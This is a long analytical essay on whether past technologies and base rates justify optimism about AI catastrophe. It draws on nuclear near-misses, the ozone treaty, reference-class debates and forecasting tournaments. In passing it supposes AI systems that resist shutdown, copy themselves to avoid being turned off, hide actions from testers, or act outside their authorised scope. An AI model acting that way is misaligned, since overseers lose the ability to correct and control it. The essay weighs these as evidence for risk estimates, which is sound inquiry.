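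In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of them from exploding. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. According to an officer on board, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another officer, helped calm him down. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket exhaust.

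Drunk drivers usually get home, but driving drunk is still a bad decision. Similarly, depending on satellites that could mistake sunlight for missiles was a bad gamble, even though it ended well.

The reverse can also happen. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base killed a soldier, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution", and the government vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease that killed several people. Hansen and Tickner count this among the four false alarms, but they doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

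To judge a gamble, we need to know the odds as well as the result. A run of nuclear crises that all ended peacefully is like the ten harmless technologies. It is good evidence that the risk of war in each crisis wasn't very high, but it hardly helps us tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent one.

An optimist can say that the safeguards held every time. Petrov's superiors, for example, might well have waited for radar confirmation before acting. The best way to settle this is to count the safeguards that were left in each case. Five would be reassuring, but according to Jones, there was only one left at Goldsboro.

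### How governments saved the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also helped to develop CFCs in the late 1920s. Refrigerators at the time used gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and for more than forty years they looked like an obvious success.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was about a third thinner each October than in earlier decades.

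Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they soon agreed to phase these chemicals out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Every country has joined, and together they have got rid of about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. According to a scientific assessment for the United Nations, published in January 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues calculated in 2009 that, without controls, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

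A danger that people prevent can later look like one that never existed. A book published in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, described the threat to the ozone layer as exaggerated, so the threat was counted among the 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk. If governments had banned CFCs completely in 1975, there might never have been an ozone hole, and Molina and Rowland's warning would look much more like it belonged on LeCun's list.

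Safeguards affect what we can infer from the record. Suppose that 20 of every 100 technologies would do great harm if nobody intervened, and that scientists, campaigners and regulators make 15 of them safe. The record then shows 95 good outcomes in 100, but that rate applies to the next technology only if people work as hard to make it safe. If they see the 95 percent and decide they needn't bother, the rate falls to 80 percent.

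Optimists can fairly cite the ozone layer as a problem that people solved. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and economies kept growing. But the conditions were favourable. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The damage was gradual, scientists could measure it, and the atmosphere can repair itself once the chlorine has gone. Governments also had time to act after the hole appeared, which they would not have if a technology's first serious failure were irreversible. An optimist who expects people to solve AI's problems in the same way needs a reason to think that smaller failures will come first and that people will respond to them.

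We were also lucky in the chemistry. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine compounds instead, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it. PreventionWeb, summarising the Agency's 2013 volume, notes that people now take up new technologies faster, so risks may spread before society understands them.

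Pessimists can reply that someone had to raise the alarm. If AI turns out well after years of warnings, that won't prove the warnings either foolish or necessary. But a pessimist who takes credit for every disaster that doesn't happen has made her view impossible to test. Molina and Rowland avoided this by describing a mechanism that other chemists could check, and people who warn about AI should do the same as far as they can. The case for acting before damage is visible is much stronger when the damage would be permanent. The ozone treaty is a partial precedent for acting that early, because governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole over the Antarctic, but two years after the British team had reported the hole.

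### Destructive power in the hands of a few

A treaty like the Montreal Protocol works because governments can find the factories. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about technologies that won't need factories. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. In 2011 Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway, which was horrifying but did not threaten humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably much easier to develop now than in the 1990s.

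Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap set of instructions that would allow a few people with an ordinary education and ordinary resources to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. But he points out that the atomic bomb would have seemed absurd to someone who knew no nuclear physics, since it involves bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry. He also mentions an experiment in which scientists accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far more lethal.

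Even a tiny share of malicious people matters once enough people have access. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a recipe in any given year. If only 1,000 people can use it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.01 percent a year. With a million people the chance is nearly 10 percent, and with 100 million someone would almost certainly use it. Avoiding disaster would then depend on the restraint of everyone with access, whereas in 1962 and 1983 it depended on the judgement of a few trained officers.

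Deutsch argued against Bostrom's urn analogy that other inventions can make a discovery less dangerous. Nielsen accepts this, but he thinks there may be some recipes against which no defence would work. The only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to them.

He expects that people will eventually discover a recipe for ruin if institutions stay as they are, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. Even an AI that did exactly what it was told could have this effect, because its user might be someone like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo. LeCun's confidence that engineers can keep AI under control would therefore not be enough to answer him.

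Nielsen doesn't argue in detail that such recipes exist, and he admits that people's views on this depend largely on intuitions from their training. He suspects that physicists and chemists take the idea more seriously than economists do because they have a better sense of how much power is hidden in matter. Intuition is weak evidence, and it is reasonable to ask for a detailed scenario. But he also explains why a convincing one may be hard to find. People who can think of one are reluctant to publish it, and if they do, others will probably act to stop it from happening.

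## Which past cases AI should be compared with

A 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of living to 80. Suppose 65 percent of women her age live that long, compared with 45 percent of those who smoke and 80 percent of those who run marathons. All three figures can be correct, and she belongs to all three groups. Hardly anyone both smokes and runs marathons, so she can't look up the rate for people like herself.

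Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as the frequency of an event in a long series, recognised that any single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help the runner, because the smokers and the marathon runners overlap and neither group contains the other. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who think of probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives AI a 2 percent chance of causing extinction has considered some facts about AI and left out others, and she needs a reason for that choice.

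An insurer with a million customers is in a better position than the runner because it can check its predictions separately for smokers, runners and many other groups, and correct the ones that turn out wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. Superhuman AI is an individual case, so the count of harmless inventions could produce a risk of 4.5 percent or 0.05 percent, depending on whether the list included teaspoons.

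### Where the outside view works

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo 1993) describes a team that in 1976 was writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a member of the team, asked everyone to write down how long the work would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked another member, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team disregarded his answer, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

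The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them while looking at his own team's plans. Kahneman and Lovallo think this is typical. People treat their problem as unique and forecast from a plan, which leaves out delays that nobody planned for. The other teams' records include such delays.

Engineers and city planners now use the method routinely. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association has told planners never to rely on engineering estimates alone. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online course, mentions that the method was used for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. The tram still opened three years late, at about twice its original budget, so the method can fail badly even when forecasters have hundreds of comparable projects.

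### When a base rate ends the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, accepts results like Kahneman's but objects to people who cite a base rate and then refuse to hear anything else. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) considers a student who plans to finish an essay eight days before the deadline. She had similar plans for her last three essays and finished each one or two days before the deadline. If she says this time will be different, we can reasonably ignore her, because the new essay is like another ball from a barrel we have already sampled many times.

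He argues that this works because there are many past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces shape them all. *The Outside View's Domain*, another of his posts, describes such cases as coming from a "structurally similar causal generator". He thinks there are no such cases for an AI that can improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of choosing a reference class with three that were proposed for an intelligence explosion. A participant on the forum LessWrong classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the great accelerations of the past. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy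 doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that in the next stage the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. He calls this exchange of favourite classes "reference class tennis".

Hanson's forecast shows that an outside view need not be reassuring. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year.

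In the discussion below the post, Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument and had debated Yudkowsky at length. He said the inside and outside views differ only by degree. Both rely on abstractions, and he wanted to know how well people had tested each one. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" have a short track record as forecasting tools. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's alternative, which is to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. That approach avoids choosing a reference class, but it relies heavily on concepts that could be wrong.

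Yudkowsky also argued that people often settle on a conclusion, find a reference class that supports it and then call the result the outside view. This is harder to do when using several classes. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) warns against relying on any single class for a difficult forecast, and quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people who do so end up claiming to know too much.

### The printing press and the alien starship

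Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. His main precedent is the printing press. No one in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of what it would lead to. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but people also used it to spread the works of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it contributed to the wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

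When people present detailed arguments that AI will kill everyone, Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also suspects that people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future, because a disaster is easier to describe than the ways millions of people would adapt to a new technology. He still supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it.

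The bias he describes is probably real, but the printing press doesn't support everything he uses it to argue. If it shows that people can't predict a technology's distant effects, it gives him no grounds for predicting that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. It is also a single case, which he chose knowing how it ended. And people can often rule an outcome out even when they can't say what will happen instead. Gutenberg's neighbours couldn't have predicted Newton or Lenin, but they could have been sure that a wooden press wouldn't kill them all, because they could see how it worked.

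Many unlikely scenarios can also add up to a substantial risk. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 20 independent ways, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent. So Cowen could be right that each scenario is unlikely and still be wrong to call the overall danger distant.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Cowen within days. His post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and we could list a hundred possibilities. That wouldn't make the chance of their killing us 1 percent, because we could always get a lower number by splitting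 the harmless scenarios into smaller ones.

An optimist might argue from a base rate that none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity. Alexander offers a different reference class. He writes that about a dozen times, a species of early humans or their relatives gave rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. This would put the base rate of extinction at about 100 percent.

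That doesn't hold up as a statistic. The older species are gone, but nearly every species eventually dies out, and nobody knows whether their successors caused it. Some may have gradually evolved into the newer species rather than being killed off by them. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for almost half a million years. The Neanderthals would be a better example for Alexander, since they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, but they were our cousins rather than our predecessors, and most people outside Africa still carry some of their DNA.

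Alexander wanted to show that someone who cites a class with a rate of zero has to explain why it is better than a class with a rate of 100 percent. He is right about this, and Cowen had given no such explanation. Alexander's argument doesn't require his own base rate to be correct, and he didn't take it at face value, since he put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent.

Alexander is less convincing about what we should believe when we are totally uncertain. He thinks a person who has no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give it a 50 percent probability. But we can't give 50 percent each to the aliens killing us, trading with us and ignoring us, because the total would be 150 percent. The probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is what he had objected to in the list of a hundred scenarios.

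He also didn't answer Cowen's argument that standing still isn't an option. Cowen expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever anyone decides about AI. He thinks that if Americans hold back on AI, they will face the upheaval without the benefits while China develops it anyway. Cowen at least compares AI with a realistic alternative, as Königs's definition of optimism requires, but his argument depends on the assumption that international cooperation is out of the question, which he supports only by mentioning the failures of bodies such as the UN.

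### Six comparisons with superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff thinks reference class tennis is less of a problem than it sounds. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one people have to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Besides past inventions, he looked at five classes to estimate what superhuman AI might do in its first fifty years. He used some to estimate the chance of extinction and others to estimate the share of the world's resources that AI might come to control. The averages below are his weighted arithmetic means, with the range of estimates in brackets.

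| Class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% (0 to 0.056%) | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% (4.7 to 50%) |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3 to 69.3%) |
| Product defects | 2.3% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | Not estimated |

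Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to new species. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the right comparison, the base rate is about 50 percent. But seven other great ape species are alive today, and as far as he knows, none has driven anything to extinction. Averaging the 50 percent over all eight great ape species gives 6 percent, and averaging it over about 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent.

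Whether other apes belong in the reference class depends on what people expect from AI, which counting species can't settle. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Other apes belong in the class if superhuman AI will merely be cleverer than we are, but not if it will exceed us as we exceed other animals.

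The comparison also bears on Alexander's rate of 100 percent, because even the most destructive species on record didn't wipe out everything it met. Freitas-Groff found that the arrival of a new species has very rarely caused another to die out, once he excluded cases in which one species evolved into another, which are the cases on Alexander's list. Some biologists hold that two very similar species can't share the same way of life for long, which would support Alexander's rate, but Freitas-Groff thinks there is little evidence for this.

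AI can be compared with known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff used only estimates with some basis in data, such as the estimate that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide strikes in about one year in 1.5 million. He expects this class to give too low an estimate for AI, because it is very hard to kill every last human by accident. An AI with a goal, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. Optimists can answer that scientists have studied the danger from asteroids much more thoroughly than the danger from AI, and that untested threats often turn out to be smaller than people feared.

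The other classes are weaker. It isn't clear how recalls of cars with faulty brakes bear on the risk of human extinction. For AI systems, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from the rate of serious incidents so far to an incident that would kill eight billion people, which he calls a poor fit. His average for AI's control of resources is also lower than the lowest estimate it is supposed to summarise, probably because of a spreadsheet error. He invites others to change the weights.

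He concludes from all the classes, including inventions, that a reasonable starting estimate for extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His average is 0.03 percent or 4 percent, depending on how he calculates it. If one class gives 10 percent and another 0.001 percent, their arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. So even someone who accepts every class on the list can change the estimate a hundredfold by choosing a different average.

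That range still excludes near-certainty in either direction. Freitas-Groff says most of his classes don't support a 50% chance of doom, so anyone nearly sure of extinction must rely on arguments about AI itself. An optimist who thinks the chance is one in a billion must do the same. Freitas-Groff recommends starting from the classes, then adjusting for such arguments according to how strong one finds them.

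His figures for control are much higher, between 5 and 60 percent with an average of 16 to 26 percent, but they are harder to interpret. A 20 percent share of the world's resources could mean that AI systems will certainly run a fifth of the economy, or that there is a one-in-five chance they will run all of it. The first might be harmless, while the second could be an existential catastrophe. Governments and companies already control a large share of resources, and many people are better off for it because they can vote, sue or shop elsewhere. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that AI control could even be good for humanity. He suggests that existential risk lies between his figures for extinction and his figures for control. That is a sensible guess as long as nobody treats the share that AI controls as the probability of a disaster.

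### AI as ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison of AI with a new species and compare it instead with electricity and the internet. They say that "AI is normal technology" is three claims in one: a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count even technologies that transformed the world as "normal". They also dismiss superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent.

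Their main argument is that new technology takes time to have an effect, because a new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of programming. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds it into a code editor, and individuals begin to write simple apps with it. Only after that, people might come to expect software made just for them. Electricity took a similar path. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, when their owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors.

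This is a better use of history than a list of failed alarms because it offers a mechanism, the slow reorganisation of work, and reasons to expect the same mechanism with AI. For example, a hospital can't replace its doctors as soon as a company releases a better model.

But the argument is about the economy, and slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect anyone from a terrorist who uses AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI had so far affected jobs much as an ordinary technology would. Economic growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he disagreed that AI's risks were like those of an ordinary technology, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't expect. He thought this could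 justify extraordinary measures by governments.

Two weeks later, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never based their view of misuse on slow adoption. They agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They want governments to strengthen many separate defences rather than rely on keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. Nuclear treaties can work because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the basic techniques of AI are widely known and rival states can catch up within months.

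Their reply makes the view more plausible but the precedent less useful. Electricity may be a good guide to how fast AI will change offices, but it is little help in predicting whether defenders will keep ahead of attackers. Computer viruses or gene synthesis would be closer comparisons for that question. Kapoor and Narayanan might be right to prefer many defences to a single barrier, but to show it they have to compare the defences and the threats, which means taking an inside view.

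The word "technology" adds to the difficulty because it covers hair clips, ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas. Some critics of techno-optimism call treating these as one kind of thing a "bucket error". The term comes from a story about a little girl who thinks a writer is someone who spells correctly, and who cries when an adult points out a mistake because she believes it means she can't be a writer. These critics say the optimist similarly puts "is a technology" and "turns out well" in the same mental bucket. Governments have banned chemical weapons, and hardly anyone thinks the world is poorer for it, but such weapons seldom appear among the examples of inventions that people were foolish to fear. A sufficiently advanced AI might fit just as well among weapons, or among alien minds.

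The criticism is stronger against the simple argument from history than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who chose a narrower class of past cases and gave reasons for it. Optimists can also keep "new technology is usually good" as a rule of thumb, provided they let strong evidence override it and check more carefully when a mistake could be disastrous.

Some optimists go further and argue that we have to use the broadest class of past cases. Nobody has a superhuman AI to examine, they say, so we can't know which narrow class it belongs to, and a broad class at least contains many cases. But many of those cases are irrelevant to AI.

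### The claim that AI is different

Defenders of the historical record complain more sharply that pessimists have a reason to reject any precedent they bring up. People have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, so perhaps they could control AI. Pessimists answer that a superintelligence would be far more capable and alien than any human captive. Neither humans nor chimpanzees pursue a single goal at any cost, so perhaps AI won't either. Pessimists answer that a more intelligent system would find unforeseen ways to do so. A shortage of chips limits how quickly AI can improve itself, but pessimists say a more intelligent system would find a way around that too.

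In each case the pessimist appeals to a machine that doesn't exist yet, and describes it so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the pessimist needs. On this view, "AI is different" is a philosophical premise that no observation can refute. That would explain why well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk as low as 1 percent or as high as 50. Critics also say that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we shouldn't expect anyone to predict the effects of an unprecedented machine by reasoning alone.

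One reply is that we can address some questions only by reasoning from concepts. History is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor one to whether AI could do all the mental work that people now do. Electricity and television never did all that work, but nobody had much reason to think they could, whereas it is easy to see how AI might. We also have to reason from concepts about whether people could permanently lose control of their machines, while remembering how easily such reasoning goes wrong.

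This reply is right, but it does not answer the complaint about evidence. A pessimist can answer it by breaking the premise "AI is different", which is too vague to test, into testable questions: whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, hide what they are doing from their testers, or speed up the design of their successors. The 2026 cases of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face reported by Fortune (2026), are some evidence that AI is less like a passive tool than electricity is. However, according to a University of Sydney commentary, that attack was the result of OpenAI's poor security and not a sign of emerging superintelligence.

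Optimists can just as easily protect their premise, that AI is a normal technology, from evidence. If they count every new ability of AI as one more useful tool and every accident as an ordinary lapse in security, nothing could show that the premise is wrong. Guessing at people's motives doesn't help either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular because people would like it to be true. People probably would like that, but their wishes aren't evidence for or against the essay's claims.

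Saying that armchair arguments forecast badly is itself a claim about a base rate, and nobody who makes it has listed the cases. Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had observed one. Many people with equally elaborate arguments have been wrong, but we would have to count both the successes and the failures to say how often such arguments fail.

### How to choose a class

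A good reference class shares a mechanism with the new case, not just a label or a resemblance. Forecasters should be able to say what made the earlier cases turn out as they did, and why the same thing would happen again. Kahneman's colleagues could do this, because the unforeseen delays that hold up one curriculum also hold up others. Someone forecasting AI's effect on wages should look at electricity and computers. Someone worried about losing control should look at cases in which one group of agents became much more capable than another. Those cases are grimmer, and include the European conquest of the Americas, but evolution gave the conquerors their desires, while an AI's goals will depend largely on how people train it.

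The reference class also needs more than the two cases the pessimist counted, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. This conflicts with the requirement that the cases share a mechanism with AI, because few past cases closely resemble it.

A forecaster can compromise by combining classes. Suppose she starts from Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates of 0.6 percent for individual inventions and 6.7 percent for new species. If she gives inventions nine tenths of the weight, her estimate is about 1.2 percent, and if she weights the two equally, it is about 3.7 percent. The weights reflect her judgement about whether AI will be more like an invention or a new species. Writing them down doesn't make them correct, but it lets an opponent see that they disagree about whether AI will act on goals of its own, rather than about past inventions.

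She should also choose the reference class before she knows what rate it gives. This is difficult with history, since most people already know that the printing press turned out well and the mammoths died out. She can use a list that somebody compiled for another purpose, as Mazur did with Lawless's controversies, or ask a colleague to choose the cases without telling him which answer she hopes for. If she can do neither, she can imagine the opposite result. An optimist who cites a hundred harmless inventions should ask whether he would still compare AI with inventions if three of them had nearly killed everyone. A pessimist who cites the extinction of *Homo habilis* might well dismiss apes as irrelevant to computers if the species were thriving today.

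## How the expectation enters estimates of AI catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster's reference class gives AI a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She then hears an argument that advanced AI systems would resist being switched off, and later reads about a test in which one did. Her expectation that new technology turns out well can affect her conclusion in three ways. It can supply the 1 percent she starts with, which she revises as evidence like the test comes in. It can make her discount arguments like the one she heard, because people made similar arguments about technologies that proved harmless. Or it can lead her to treat the risk as negligible until worried people prove their case.

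### Revising a starting number

Two forecasters might agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If the first has a prior of 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, the evidence multiplies her odds by ten, making them 10 to 999, and raises her probability to about 1 percent. If the second has a prior of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, his odds become 10 to 19 and his probability rises to about 34 percent.

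| How much likelier the evidence is if AI is dangerous | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1% | 34% |
| 100 times | 9% | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 98% |

Both forecasters have revised correctly, though the first may seem to be ignoring the evidence and the second to be panicking. His odds started at about 53 times hers, and that ratio stays the same however much evidence they share. The record of past inventions can't settle whose starting odds were right, because the rate depends on which inventions a forecaster counts.

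### Discounting arguments for danger

A sceptic may also dispute the factor of ten. If the evidence is an argument, its strength depends on how often people make equally persuasive arguments about harmless technologies.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies cause a disaster, and that people give persuasive warnings about all 50 and about 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Warnings are ten times as common among the dangerous technologies, and 50 of the 145 warnings, or 34 percent, are right. If people had warned about 475 of the harmless technologies instead, warnings would be only twice as common among the dangerous ones, and fewer than 10 percent would be right. A forecaster who knows that false alarms are common should therefore give less weight to the next warning.

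A forecaster can easily adjust too far. The 34 percent already reflects the fact that only 5 percent of the technologies are dangerous. If she learns that about a third of such warnings come true, and then lowers her estimate again because most technology is harmless, she has counted the same fact twice. Multiplying 34 percent by 5 percent gives less than 2 percent, although the record supports an estimate of 34 percent.

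The size of the discount also needs evidence, and a list of famous false alarms doesn't provide it. More than half the warnings in Mazur's sample were valid, which would justify only a mild discount, although his cases were ordinary health hazards and not threats to the whole species. A discount on arguments also shouldn't apply equally to observations. If engineers find that an AI system has copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, old warnings about trains have little bearing on that finding.

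### Demanding proof

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down Andreessen's case against existential risk into its premises. He holds that untestable claims are speculation, not science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a software bug or blind rule-following could derail it. He concludes that the fear is unfounded.

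The argument also depends on the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. *Why They Disagree* lists this premise as implicit because Andreessen relies on it without stating it. "Extraordinary" here can only mean that the claim has a very low prior probability, so the demand for proof depends on the prior it appears to replace.

The demand is arithmetically sound. To raise a probability from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, a person needs evidence that is 999 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 5 percent, she needs a factor of only 19. But evidence that falls short of proof should still raise her estimate. With a prior of 0.1 percent and a factor of 100, she should put the risk at about 9 percent, and someone who treats the danger as absent because it is unproven ignores that 9 percent.

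The alleged contradiction is weaker. A programmer who misplaces a minus sign could produce a chess program that plays skillfully to lose. Many researchers worry about this combination of high capability and the wrong goal.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a fairer way to demand evidence. It advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't, and it reports the answers as "belief" and "plausibility". Suppose an analyst assigns 10 percent of her confidence to evidence for a catastrophe and 30 percent to evidence against one, and leaves 60 percent unassigned because she doesn't know. Belief is then 10 percent, and plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against doesn't rule out, is 70 percent. A single estimate would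 hide that gap. The method also requires optimists to provide evidence, since plausibility stays high without evidence of safety, even if there is no evidence of danger. How much proof anyone should need before acting is partly a question of values.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when optimists and pessimists about AI argue with each other. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The superforecasters had excellent records in earlier contests, mostly on political questions that resolved within about two years. The experts came from several fields, including AI, biology and nuclear weapons.

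*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, defined in this tournament as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI.

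The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts would supply the knowledge and the superforecasters the skill at prediction, so the two groups should have converged, but they hardly did. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in a few months of discussion that also covered a dozen other topics.

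Another explanation is that the forecasters differed in outlook. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) found that people who expected more danger from biology also expected more from AI and nuclear weapons. The same held for dangers that seem unrelated. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should expect every emergency to go worse. But we would also see this pattern if people brought a general optimism or pessimism to each question and adjusted it a little for the details.

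*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that the experts were more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters were to be too optimistic. Superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, but an expert on engineered viruses can go through a whole career without anything correcting her pessimism. This is a good point about incentives to learn, but it is less persuasive about extinction, because nobody has ever received feedback on that.

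### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

By the time Alexander published this explanation in July 2023, the institute had already run a study that could test it. In April and May of that year, the institute gathered 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In the tournament, each of the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

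The sceptics read Karnofsky's long series of essays on why this could be the most important century. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise their opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After two months, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The concerned group's median odds were still roughly 200 times the sceptics'.

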